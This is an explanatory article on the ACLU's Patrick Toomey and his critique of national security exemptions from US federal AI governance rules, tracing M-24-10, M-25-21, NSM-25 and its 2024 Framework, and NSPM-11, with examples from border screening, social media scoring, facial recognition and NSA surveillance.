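# Patrick Toomey on National Security Exemptions from Federal AI Rules

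## Which government AI systems are exempt from the federal rules?

National security exemptions exclude certain agencies, computer systems or uses from the US government's rules for its own use of artificial intelligence (AI). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and technology management, sets the general rules. They cover AI that helps decide, for example, who receives a benefit, whom investigators treat as a suspect or who may enter the country. Much of the AI used in intelligence and defense work is exempt, and presidents have governed it through separate directives.

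Patrick Toomey is deputy director of the National Security Project at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), according to his biography there. He is not Pat Toomey, the former senator from Pennsylvania. In *Statement of Patrick Toomey* (2023), written for a Senate forum, he said he leads the ACLU's work on AI and national security. He calls the split in the federal AI rules a "two-tiered approach" and wants Congress to reject it.

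### What counts as a national security system

The broadest exemption turns on a definition that Congress wrote for computer security, long before anyone was drafting rules for AI. It now stands in section 3552 of title 44 of the US Code. As govinfo's *Title 44* gives the text, a national security system is any information system that an agency uses or operates, directly or through a contractor, and that meets at least one of six tests:

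- It involves intelligence activities.
- It involves cryptologic activities (making and breaking codes, and intercepting signals) related to national security.
- It involves command and control of military forces.
- It involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon.
- It is critical to the direct fulfillment of a military or intelligence mission.
- Procedures for classified information protect it at all times.

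Congress excluded routine administrative software, such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel systems, but only from the fifth test. A personnel database that holds classified records can therefore still qualify under the sixth.

The definition clearly covers a National Security Agency (NSA) system that sorts intercepted foreign communications, and clearly excludes an unclassified payroll system for soldiers, even though the Army runs it. The Automated Targeting System at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is harder to place. As Toomey describes it, the system applies secret rules to biographic and other data to judge whether a person threatens national security, and its output can lead to a long detention at the border or an unexplained visa denial. Screening travelers is ordinary civilian law enforcement, which suggests the system falls outside the definition. But the system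 also draws on terrorism watchlists, and an official could argue that its use "involves intelligence activities". Toomey does not say how DHS classifies it.

Each agency decides for itself whether a system counts as a national security system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, published instructions for this in William Barker's *Guideline for Identifying an Information System as a National Security System* (2003). The guideline tells each agency head to appoint an official to decide, and it provides a checklist of six questions that match the six tests. A "yes" to any question is enough to qualify the system. Agencies may use their own form instead, provided they follow the legal definition. The guideline is still in use. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refers to the same checklist in its *Authorizing Official Program Guidance Documents*.

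A system can also change status after it goes into service. Under Barker's guideline, if the manager of a military or intelligence mission concludes that an existing system is critical to the mission, the manager must notify the agency that owns it, and the system then becomes a national security system. It stops being one when the mission ends or no longer depends on it. If the agency disagrees, it can take the dispute to two executive branch bodies: OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency group that sets security standards for such systems.

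The boundary still causes problems in civilian agencies. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), a cybersecurity directive, President Trump ordered every agency to keep a yearly inventory of its national security systems and make it available to the director of the NSA. He also gave the committee 60 days to set up a working group to "deconflict" which civilian-agency systems count. For cybersecurity, he used a wider definition than the one in OMB's AI rules, adding two categories from the next section of the Code.

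### Exemption by system, exemption by agency, and waiver

An AI tool can go without OMB's safeguards because of the system it runs in or the agency that uses it, or because an official waives a requirement. The first two exemptions are set in advance, so nobody has to justify them case by case. A waiver requires a particular official to decide in writing that the agency need not follow a rule that otherwise applies to the tool.

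Whether a face-matching program is exempt depends on the agency that uses it and the network it runs on. On a classified State Department network, it is exempt because the network is classified, even though State is mostly a civilian department. At the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), it is exempt from the main safeguards even on an unclassified network, because the CIA belongs to the intelligence community, the group of agencies and offices that carry out US intelligence work. At an airport checkpoint, on an unclassified Department of Homeland Security system, the safeguards apply unless the department's chief AI officer waives one of them.

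When an exemption depends on the agency, it can be unclear how much of the agency is exempt. The executive order that Barker quotes in his glossary lists only "the intelligence elements" of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) as part of the intelligence community. But when the Justice Department's inspector general announced an audit of AI at the department's intelligence components, it counted "the FBI in its entirety", along with one office of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DOJ OIG, 2024). If the whole bureau counts, the exemption can reach the software that agents use in a bank robbery case, which would otherwise stay under the ordinary rules.

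### How the exemptions entered the AI rules

Congress passed the Advancing American AI Act in December 2022 as part of the annual defense authorization law. The act directs OMB to require each agency to keep an inventory of its current and planned AI uses for five years (*Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2022, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). Agencies must publish these inventories as far as law and policy allow, while protecting sensitive law enforcement and national security information.

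Two clauses narrow that duty. Section 7225(d) exempts the Department of Defense from the inventory section only, so the department remained subject to the rest of the act, including its provisions on privacy and civil rights in AI contracts. Section 7228 exempts every element of the intelligence community from the entire act. Both exemptions apply by agency, regardless of what a given system does.

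President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set AI apart by system instead. Section 4.8, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests with Privacy*, called for a separate memorandum to cover any AI that forms part of a national security system or that the military and intelligence agencies use in their work. Toomey lists the section among the exemptions, though strictly it placed this AI under separate rules rather than exempting it from all rules. Those rules did not exist until Biden issued NSM-25 a year later, and Trump has since rescinded that memorandum.

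### What M-24-10 required

Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, issued the general rules, known as M-24-10, on March 28, 2024, in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The rules excluded AI "being used as a component of a National Security System." A footnote listed the policies that governed such systems in the meantime, including the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons and ethics principles for the intelligence community.

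Among all other systems, the heaviest duties fell on two categories. AI is rights-impacting if its output is a principal basis for a decision about a specific person or entity, with a legal or similarly significant effect on civil rights, privacy, equal opportunity or access to critical government services. AI is safety-impacting if its output is a principal basis for a decision that could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

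Young attached long lists of uses that agencies had to presume were in one category or the other. The rights list included face matching by law enforcement, crime forecasting, and immigration-related risk assessments of people who intend to travel to the United States. That last entry appears to describe part of the Automated Targeting System's work, but M-24-10 applied to the system only if it is not a national security system. The safety list included "applying kinetic force", which would have covered an armed police robot but not AI built into a military weapon, because that AI is part of a national security system and so fell outside the memo.

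Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to bring both categories up to a set of minimum practices or stop using the AI, though OMB could grant a one-time extension of up to a year. Before using a tool, an agency had to:

- write an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, its risks and the quality of its data, and drop the tool if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks;
- test it in conditions as close as possible to real use;
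- have someone not directly involved in building it review the results.

Once the tool was running, the agency had to monitor it, repeat the human review at least once a year, train its operators, keep humans accountable for significant decisions and describe the tool publicly in plain language.

Agencies had further duties when they used rights-impacting AI. They had to check whether a tool performed worse for some demographic groups, correct disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, and consult affected communities. They also had to notify people when AI had helped produce an adverse decision about them and, where practicable, offer human review and a way to opt out of the AI and deal with a human instead. Young allowed some exceptions. For example, agencies could delay notice during an active investigation and did not have to offer an opt-out in criminal investigations.

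Young "encouraged" intelligence agencies to follow these minimum practices but did not require them to. Young also excused them from the AI use case inventory and from sharing their code and data. Under the memo's table of deadlines, they still had to appoint a chief AI officer and publish a compliance plan.

The Defense Department was only partly exempt. It did not have to list its AI uses individually, but it had to publish yearly totals showing how many uses fell within the memo's scope, how many affected rights or safety, and whether those complied with the minimum practices. These practices applied to the department's AI except in national security systems and in its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA.

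Each agency's chief AI officer could waive requirements but could not delegate that power. The officer had to find, based on a written risk assessment of the specific system, that following a requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency had to publish a summary of the waiver and its reasons, as far as law and policy allowed. A chief AI officer could also determine that a use on the presumed lists did not meet the definition, which exempted it from all the minimum practices. That decision also required its own risk assessment and a report to OMB.

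### What applies now

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but M-24-10 initially remained in effect. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that the revocation did not address what agencies had already done under the order. A second order, issued three days into the term, began a review of those actions, and OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 on April 3, 2025. In the White House announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" for the government's slow adoption of AI.

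The new memo merges the two older categories into one, "high-impact AI". Agencies had 365 days to document that they were following the minimum practices, a deadline that passed in April 2026. AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025) reproduces the memo in full, apart from footnotes and tables.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| AI in national security systems | Not covered | Not covered |
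| Intelligence agencies | Free of minimum practices and inventory | Same |
| Defense Department inventory | No list of uses, but yearly totals | No list of uses; main text has no duty to publish totals |
| Who grants waivers | Agency's chief AI officer | Same |
| Pilot programs in real-world use | Minimum practices apply | Exempt, on conditions |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Required for rights-impacting AI | No specific duty |
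| Opt-out to a human | Where practicable, for rights-impacting AI | No general duty |
| Human review and appeal | Where practicable, for rights-impacting AI | When appropriate, for high-impact AI |

Many of the civilian safeguards survived the change of administration. The rules still require testing before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring, operator training and human oversight, and agencies must still stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. The standard for a waiver is almost word for word the same, and agencies must still publish summaries of their waivers.

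The rules now require less on discrimination, and agencies no longer have a separate duty to look for disparities between demographic groups and correct them. Impact assessments must still cover effects on civil rights and any plans to mitigate unlawful discrimination, and agencies must still monitor for possible violations of civil rights law. Instead of consulting affected communities, agencies must give users and the public a way to send feedback "where appropriate".

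Agencies can also now remove a tool from the high-impact category more easily. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could decide that a use presumed to be in the category didn't belong in it, and the agency had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Under the text AGORA reproduces, another "appropriate agency official" can decide and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB sees the determination on request. The agency must still publish a summary. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies them, people can opt in or out when possible, and the agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

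The list of presumed uses is also shorter and no longer includes emotion detection. The entry on border and immigration risk assessments now covers only foreign nationals seeking access to the country, while the earlier one covered anyone intending to travel there. The list still includes risk assessments of individuals "in law enforcement contexts", so a tool that scores returning US citizens could fall under that entry if the agency regards border screening as law enforcement.

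OMB kept the 2024 exclusion for national security systems in the same words. It also kept AI in those systems outside the scope of the council that coordinates AI across agencies. NSPM-11, which Trump signed on June 5, 2026, now covers AI in national security work. It replaces NSM-25 and the guidance issued with it.

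## Why does Toomey say the riskiest uses get the weakest protection?

Toomey made the two-tiered argument on December 6, 2023, in a statement for the Senate AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings between senators and invited experts. At the time M-24-10 was only a draft, and Biden had not yet issued the separate memorandum on national security AI. Toomey does not number his premises, but they amount to this:

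1. National security agencies use AI to help decide whom to watch, whom to put on a watchlist, whom to search at the border and whom to label a threat. Mistakes here can do serious harm.
2. The public knows next to nothing about these systems, so people harmed by a mistake can seldom discover or contest it.
3. The exemptions remove required safeguards, such as testing and impact assessment, from these same uses.
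4. So protection is weakest where the risk to people is greatest.

He adds that the harm falls disproportionately on immigrants and on racial and religious minorities, and that every arm of the government owes people equal protection and due process.

Toomey's wording is more careful than the fourth line. He says these uses present "some of the greatest harms and risks", but he does not rank them against civilian ones. A ranking would be hard to defend because civilian uses can also do serious harm. In comments sent to OMB the day before, the ACLU (2023) described an Idaho formula that cut some disabled or poor people's Medicaid benefits by more than 30 percent without explanation. Toomey's argument does not depend on a ranking, because even if the risks are only comparable, the government still has to explain why it requires less protection for national security uses.

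AI makes secret agencies harder to oversee than secrecy alone does. Just Security's *The Double Black Box* points out that unlawful activity inside these agencies is already hard to detect. When they use an opaque model, it is also hard to tell whether a particular use was legal or who is responsible for an error.

### Border screening

Toomey's first example is the Automated Targeting System, the border screening system whose legal status is uncertain. Homeland Security offices also use it to vet applicants for immigration benefits, look for fraud and build cases for stripping naturalized Americans of their citizenship. The department's privacy assessments describe these programs. In 2023, nobody outside the government knew how the system made its predictions or how often they were right, and the people it flagged received no notice.

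In a 2024 filing to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, the ACLU and the Brennan Center said it was unclear whether the Automated Targeting System used AI (*Comment of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center*). But they also found an entry in Homeland Security's public inventory showing that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) used machine learning to score travelers at ports of entry, partly on data from that system.

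OMB's draft definition of AI left out software that follows only human-written rules. If people wrote all the targeting rules, the civilian safeguards would not have applied to them, even without a national security exemption. The ACLU asked OMB to make clear that the definition covered simpler statistical tools.

There is more evidence for the worry about bias. The ACLU and Brennan Center cite government figures from February 2024 showing that more than a third of the people on the terrorism watchlist that feeds the system had one of five common Muslim men's names. CBP had also used its screening rules to find new people for the watchlist. If the agency refines its rules or trains a model on that watchlist, an early mistake can look like evidence that the rules were right. The two groups thought it likely that agencies trained models this way, but had no public confirmation.

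### Social media scoring

In Toomey's second example, Homeland Security buys commercial tools that scan social media posts for "sentiment", pick out "derogatory" information and assign people risk scores. The ACLU and others obtained documents showing that agencies had used some of these tools on US citizens and permanent residents as well as on refugees and asylum seekers. The documents did not show what data the tools relied on, what counted as derogatory, or what officials did with a score.

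By July 2024, the ACLU and Brennan Center could also cite some purchases. The FBI had bought 5,000 licenses for Babel X, a monitoring platform that estimates the attitudes of the people it tracks. CBP also had access to it, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement had licensed a rival product.

There was little sign that any of this worked. An OMB office rejected a Homeland Security plan to collect more social media identifiers from travelers because the department had not shown that the identifiers were useful. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) later found that social media checks did very little to improve the screening of visa applicants. Both findings concern social media checks in general, so they don't show whether AI would do better. Faiza Patel, who directs the Brennan Center's national security program, told the same Senate forum that there was "scant" public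 evidence that many national security AI tools were effective (Patel (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*).

Some of the bias evidence is out of date. The two groups cite a 2021 Stanford finding that an OpenAI language model associated Muslims with violence, but that model is now several generations old. The finding doesn't show how today's tools perform, but it is a good reason to test whatever an agency uses now, as the minimum practices would require.

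### Facial recognition

Toomey's facial recognition example is Janus, a program of the intelligence agencies' research arm. In a 2019 presentation that the ACLU obtained through a lawsuit, officials said they wanted to recognize "millions of subjects" in video, from partly hidden faces and from more than half a mile away. Janus is weak evidence of harm, because the FBI was still developing it and used it only for research and education, according to a 2021 congressional watchdog report cited by the ACLU and Brennan Center.

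The face searches the FBI actually runs are a better example. Agents have run them in "assessments", a type of inquiry they can open without suspecting anyone of a crime. The known harms, though, come from ordinary policing. In 2023 the ACLU counted at least six Black people whom police had wrongly arrested and jailed after false matches. Someone who is arrested goes to court and has a defense lawyer, who may find out about the match. If an intelligence analyst acts on a false match, the person may never learn why they are under surveillance. This supports Toomey's point about visibility, but it also means that nobody outside the agencies can say how often analysts act on false matches.

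### NSA surveillance

The NSA best illustrates the argument. Its officials have said that the agency has used AI "for a very long time" and have publicly described using it to identify speakers, transcribe speech and summarize intelligence. Toomey says AI "may" also help choose surveillance targets, though that remains a guess. The ACLU and Brennan Center ask how, if AI is used this way, software would decide that there is a "reasonable belief" about a target's location or citizenship, as the NSA's rules require.

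The strongest public evidence comes from an April 2023 opinion of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Section 702 lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including their communications with Americans. The court noted that the NSA had automated the processing and searching of this data, and said the agency might soon automate the analysis that picks out travelers for extra scrutiny, with no human inspecting the data.

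Language models have since increased the risks. Feldman (2026) writes in *The Collection Fallacy* that intelligence analysts increasingly use them on raw intercepted material in classified settings. In July 2026, Patel explained how this could affect Americans' privacy in Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. The NSA had nearly 350,000 foreign targets under Section 702 in 2025, and it has refused to say how many Americans' messages it collects incidentally. The rules for handling those messages assume that people, rather than language models, will read them.

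For example, agencies are generally supposed to delete unreviewed information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official finds in writing that it serves a foreign intelligence need. An AI model can draft thousands of these findings. The official still has to sign each one, but the signature becomes a weaker safeguard as the number of findings grows.

AI could also weaken the protections for Americans' names. Intelligence reports usually replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and an analyst who wants the name has to file a request, which the agency logs. A model that processes enough reports together could identify the person without anyone filing a request. Section 702 rules apply when an analyst searches for an American's name or email address, and those searches leave a record. But a model searches by meaning, so if an analyst asks who is organizing a protest,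 it can identify a particular American whose name nobody entered.

Patel's Just Security article does not document any case of this happening. Anything the surveillance court has written about AI in the program is classified. The concern is greater for collection under Executive Order 12333, which allows bulk interception overseas with no court involved. Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but the surveillance did not stop. ARI's *Security Without a Blank Check* explains that existing court certifications allow it to continue until March 2027.

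### The remedy, and how the ACLU pressed for it

Toomey wants national security agencies to provide equivalent protections "wherever possible", especially when their AI affects people in the United States. In effect, he would replace blanket exemptions with something closer to waivers. An agency could modify a requirement only for a specific use, and only where a national security need strictly justifies it. The change would have to be publicly tailored to that need and subject to "robust oversight". He suggested that the president extend OMB's draft rules to these agencies, with Congress legislating if necessary.

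Even if Congress adopted all of this, agencies would still struggle to test threat predictions. An agency can test whether software transcribes Arabic correctly by having someone check the transcript, but Patel points out in Just Security that threat predictions have no known correct answers to check against. If a model flags someone who never attacks anyone, the model may have been wrong, or something may have changed the person's plans. The civilian safeguards could not supply evidence that such a tool works, but they would force an agency to look for it and to stop using the tool if its benefits did not outweigh its risks.

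The ACLU made the same demand of OMB. Congress had exempted intelligence agencies from the Advancing American AI Act, but the ACLU argued that nothing in the act stopped OMB from applying its minimum practices to them. Biden's executive order excluded national security systems rather than whole agencies, so OMB could have covered an intelligence agency's other systems, and the ACLU asked it to. Where the law did limit OMB, the ACLU wanted Congress and the president to change it.

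OMB kept the exemptions in its final memo, released in March 2024. The ACLU welcomed the memo's broad list of uses presumed to affect rights and safety, and its greater openness about waivers, but said the exceptions for national security and law enforcement "significantly undercut" the protections.

A year later, with Trump's review of Biden's AI policies under way, the ACLU (2025) and twelve other organizations asked OMB's director, Russell Vought, to keep the public inventories and minimum practices. They reminded him that Trump had created the first inventories himself, in a 2020 executive order. Their letter does not mention the national security exemption. The omission makes tactical sense, since Toomey's remedy would achieve little without a civilian baseline to extend. OMB kept much of that baseline in M-25-21.

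### How far the exemptions reach his examples

Several of Toomey's examples involve Homeland Security, and the civilian rules applied there unless a tool ran in a national security system or an intelligence office used it. He knew this. His statement praises OMB's draft for covering face matching and risk assessments of people entering the country. Sorted by agency, his examples look like this:

| Use | Did M-24-10's minimum practices apply to rights-impacting AI? |
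|---|---|
| Border screening by CBP | Yes, unless it was a national security system |
| Social media scoring by CBP or immigration enforcement | Yes, on the same condition |
| Social media monitoring by Homeland Security's intelligence office | No |
| Face matching by CBP | Yes, on the same condition |
| Face matching by the FBI | Depends on how much of the bureau counts as intelligence |
| NSA collection and analysis | No |

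The boundaries are the same under M-25-21. So the third premise is true of the NSA and of the CIA, which Toomey names but does not discuss in detail. It is true of border screening only if officials use their discretion to get around the rules.

The ACLU pointed out that the cybersecurity law behind the definition of a national security system generally defers to agency heads, which gives agencies plenty of discretion over which systems get that label. That deference is reasonable when an agency is protecting its own networks, but much less so when the question is what a system does to other people. The group feared that agencies would use the label to shield ordinary policing and immigration tools, and asked OMB to make them report each decision to apply it, with their reasons.

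The ACLU also warned that the law enforcement exceptions to the inventory and notice requirements could become so broad that the requirements rarely apply. It wanted OMB to define the "unacceptable impediment" that justifies a waiver and to state that ordinary administrative burden does not count.

All of this shows how Homeland Security could avoid the safeguards, but not that it did. An undisclosed decision to call something a national security system would leave little public trace, so the fear is hard to confirm or dismiss.

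The riskiest uses still have some protection. Surveillance law limited what the NSA could do with Americans' data before anyone wrote AI rules. In November 2024, The Spokesman-Review reported on guidance that required intelligence officials to consult the Justice Department and ODNI before feeding FISA data into an AI system. But a legal consultation about the data does not establish whether the model is accurate.

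### The case for separate rules

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, took the opposing view when Biden issued NSM-25 in October 2024. In *Implications of Biden's national security memorandum for artificial intelligence*, R Street noted that OMB had designed its rules for civilian agencies, while the Defense Department had already done extensive work on AI policy. It argued that adversaries "will not respect guardrails and limits", so the government should avoid unduly restricting national security uses and falling behind. R Street still wanted the United States to use AI responsibly, under rules that officials could revise as the technology changed.

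*The Digital Case Officer* (2025), by SCSP, a think tank concerned with technological competition, makes the argument about speed concrete. It says that China and other adversaries are moving to deploy AI at scale, and that this makes some traditional spying methods too risky to use. An agency that spends months on an assessment may lose a source in the meantime.

Secrecy is also a problem. The NSA could hardly follow M-24-10's notice rule if that meant telling a suspected foreign spy that its software had flagged them.

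Toomey and Patel addressed secrecy in April 2024, in Just Security's *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence*. They accepted that some details should stay classified and that OMB's rules would need adjusting. But an agency can test a system and assess its impact without publishing the results. They proposed that officials review the test results and impact assessments for declassification, release what they could, and publish a summary where redactions would make a document unreadable. They also wanted a narrow definition of national security systems, with public examples. This is a good answer to the secrecy objection, because the need to withhold information doesn't justify skipping the tests.

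Toomey's remedy would allow exceptions for specific uses. An urgent military operation could presumably qualify, but he does not say how quickly an agency could get an exception. Speed also carries risks. The ACLU and Brennan Center cite early 2024 reporting on Maven, a military targeting system. By one estimate, AI could let a commander approve 80 targets an hour instead of 30, but Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures are old and the software has probably improved, but only testing would show by how much.

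The military argument does not apply to most of what Toomey complains about. Rivalry with China may justify different rules for a battlefield system, but it is a poor reason to exempt software that scores American travelers.

Toomey and Patel's Just Security article pointed to the surveillance court as a working model of openness. Officials must review the court's significant opinions for declassification and release as much as practicable. The published opinions have described both how surveillance works and how agencies broke the rules. The model depends on the government following that requirement. *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, October 2026) accused the Trump administration of breaking the law to hide its misuse of Section 702 from the public.

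## How did the separate rules for national security AI compare, and what replaced them?

President Biden issued the separate rules for national security AI on October 24, 2024. NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is mostly about other matters, such as computing power, foreign AI talent and faster purchasing. But in section 4.2 Biden ordered a "national security-focused counterpart" to M-24-10, as consistent as possible with OMB's rules. That counterpart, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), came out the same day.

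While OMB's rules were still a draft, Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations* warned that separate rules for national security AI would be "likely less protective". The separate rules were mostly no less protective than OMB's on testing, but they let the public and the people affected find out less.

The 2024 Framework applied to AI used as a component of a national security system, which M-24-10 excluded. Together, the two were supposed to cover every federal use of AI, but OMB had excused intelligence agencies from M-24-10's minimum practices. If one of those agencies used a risky tool outside a national security system, neither set of practices applied. This gap probably affected few tools, because the legal definition of a national security system includes any system that involves intelligence activities.

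### What the 2024 Framework banned

M-24-10 had no list of forbidden uses. The 2024 Framework did, and as Liang (2024), in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, notes, agencies could not waive it. They were not to use AI to:

- profile, target or track people based solely on their exercise of legally protected rights, such as free speech;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
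- unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as ethnicity, sex, disability or religion;
- detect someone's emotional state, except for a "lawful and justified reason";
- infer traits such as religion, race or political identity from biometric data alone;
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status or entry to the country;
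- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader;
- take humans out of actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

The listed bans are narrower than they look, because two cover only conduct that is already unlawful and others apply only to actions based "solely" on a given factor. Faiza Patel pointed out in Just Security that agencies can typically cite a reason besides speech for targeting someone. If an analyst tracks a protest organizer because of both the protests and a recent trip abroad, the first ban does not apply.

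The bans also covered only uses with a forbidden "intent or purpose". A threat-scoring model that performed badly for Muslims because of a skewed watchlist would not have violated the bans if nobody intended that result. That kind of failure was left to the rules for high-impact uses.

### High-impact uses and the minimum practices

A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to, among other things, civil rights, privacy, safety or national security itself. Agencies had to presume that certain uses were high-impact. One was classifying a person as a suspected terrorist or other national security threat, when that label could affect the person's liberty, job, immigration status or ability to enter the country. This category covers much of what worries Toomey about watchlists and border screening. Another presumed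 high-impact use was tracking or identifying people in real time based solely on biometrics, for military or law enforcement action.

The list also included the presumed uses from M-24-10's appendix, if they occurred inside the United States, affected US persons or concerned immigration. It did not include choosing foreigners abroad for surveillance, though an agency could have decided that a tool for doing so fit the general definition. A separate Defense Department directive continued to govern autonomous weapons.

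Agencies had 180 days, until late April 2025, to start following the minimum practices. Before using a high-impact tool, an agency had to set out the tool's purpose and expected benefit, show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, and drop the tool if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks. It had to test the tool in a realistic setting and look for significant differences in accuracy between demographic groups. It also had to train operators on the tool's likely failures, guard against overreliance on it, and make clear who was accountable for decisions. Once the tool was running, the agency had to keep monitoring it, with human reviews "at appropriate intervals", whereas OMB had required reviews at least once a year.

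The 2024 Framework also required agencies to document where a tool's data came from, whether the source was reliable, and whether the data covered the range of inputs the tool would meet in use. If a vendor would not share its training data, the agency had to obtain a description sufficient to assess the data. OMB's M-24-10 already required agencies to assess data quality, so the two sets of rules were similar on this point, although Patel welcomed the Framework's data checks as an addition to OMB's rules.

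### Waivers, inventories and public reports

Waivers worked much as they did under M-24-10, except that the chief AI officer had to consult the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers or other relevant officials. A waiver lasted up to a year and could be renewed. The chief AI officer had to report it to the agency's leaders immediately, and to the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days.

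The 2024 Framework kept OMB's two grounds for a waiver almost unchanged and added a third, "exceptionally grave damage to national security". The addition probably changed little, because an official who could show damage on that scale could presumably also show an "unacceptable impediment" to the agency's operations, which was already one of OMB's grounds.

Each agency had to send the national security adviser a yearly list of its high-impact uses, including those under waivers, with the risks and how it was managing them. FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. ‘squandering’ its lead* pointed out that agencies did not have to publish this list, unlike the civilian inventories. They did have to publish yearly waiver totals and any categories they added to the banned or high-impact lists. Oversight officials' annual reports were to be public as far as classification allowed.

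| | M-24-10 | 2024 Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI outside national security systems; intelligence agencies free of the minimum practices | AI in national security systems |
| Testing | Realistic tests and independent review | Realistic tests; independent review "to the extent practicable" |
| Notice and appeal | For people affected by rights-impacting AI, with exceptions | Only for federal personnel and people with federal job offers |
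| Waivers | Chief AI officer decides, tells OMB within 30 days and recertifies yearly | Chief AI officer decides and tells the national security adviser within three days; one year, renewable |
| Publication | Use case inventory and waiver summaries, with exceptions | Waiver totals; no public inventory |
| Outside oversight | OMB | National security adviser; waivers also go into civil liberties reports |

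The rules differed most on notice and appeal. If an agency used AI in deciding to deny an employee access to classified information, it had to tell the employee and, where practicable, offer human review. It did not have to do either for a traveler it had labeled a threat using the same software.

### The demands of July 2024 and the verdicts of October

Three months before the rules came out, twelve organizations, including the ACLU, and three individual experts sent the White House a letter, published by the Brennan Center (2024). They asked officials to use M-24-10 as the baseline and to make waivers time-limited and strictly necessary. The rules largely followed M-24-10 on assessment and testing. They also put a time limit on waivers, but allowed them for an "unacceptable impediment", a looser standard than strict necessity.

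The signatories got much less on bans. They wanted the government to prohibit or heavily restrict profiling and risk scoring, predictive policing, social media monitoring, mass surveillance and AI that selects targets for strikes. The White House put several of these in the high-impact category, which let agencies continue using them after completing the paperwork. The signatories' clearest success was on emotion detection, although there was an exception.

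The signatories also wanted the government to disclose which systems the new rules covered, report regularly to Congress, and give a stronger Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board or an equivalent body the power to check compliance. They wrote that agencies should not "grade [their] own homework", but the White House created no such outside check.

The ACLU's main objection on October 24 was that the policy imposed "few substantive safeguards" and mostly let agencies decide for themselves how to reduce the risks, according to Liang. Toomey said the approach lacked "transparency, independent oversight, and built-in mechanisms for individuals to obtain accountability". He told FedScoop that national security agencies "must not be left to police themselves". In ABC News' *New rules for US national security agencies balance AI's promise*, he said that if developing these systems was urgent,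 as the administration maintained, then so was adopting safeguards for rights and privacy.

The phrase "few substantive safeguards" understates the rules. An agency that followed them would have had to test a watchlisting model, check it for bias and abandon it if the risks were too high. The ACLU had wanted OMB to extend these same steps to intelligence agencies. Toomey's own three complaints are more accurate, because the agency that wanted the tool did write the assessment, supply or choose the reviewer and grant the waiver. Civilian agencies also did most of this for themselves, but they had to answer to OMB and publish much of the result.

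Three former White House officials gave more mixed reviews in Just Security. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, asked whether NSM-25 placed meaningful limits on national security AI and answered "kind of, maybe". He found the 2024 Framework more promising, and liked its bans, its close alignment with OMB's rules, and that officials could update it without rewriting the president's memorandum. Overall, he thought the administration had gone further than it had to.

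Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, credited the administration with taking the problem seriously. But she argued that an agency working in secret should have to justify its decisions to people at some distance from them, and NSM-25 did not require any reports to Congress. The 2024 Framework was slightly better. It required civil liberties officers to describe every waiver, with the reasons and evidence, in reports that a 2007 law already required them to send to congressional committees and the oversight board. Deeks also recommended that an interagency group led by the National Security Council review high-impact uses, but the final rules had each agency review its own.

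Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, called the memorandum a "watershed moment" because agencies had been working under a patchwork of rules. Her main worry was that an agency could waive the protections when its mission seemed to require it, and no outside board would review the decision. She welcomed the whistleblower provisions but didn't think they could replace such a board.

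### What NSPM-11 changed

Patel had warned that the rules might not outlast the administration that wrote them. Trump kept them for more than 16 months, then rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). That also ended the 2024 Framework. It is less clear whether "associated guidance" includes the internal policies that departments wrote to carry out the Framework, since Trump separately told agencies to update their policies once new guidance was ready.

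In the memorandum, Trump justified the change by blaming earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and for dangerous dependence on single vendors. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) added that NSM-25 had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates", but it did not identify the mandates or give an example of a tool that the rules had delayed. The complaint about vendors is odd, because Biden had told officials to recommend procurement rules that would give the government a wide range of AI systems and help new companies compete.

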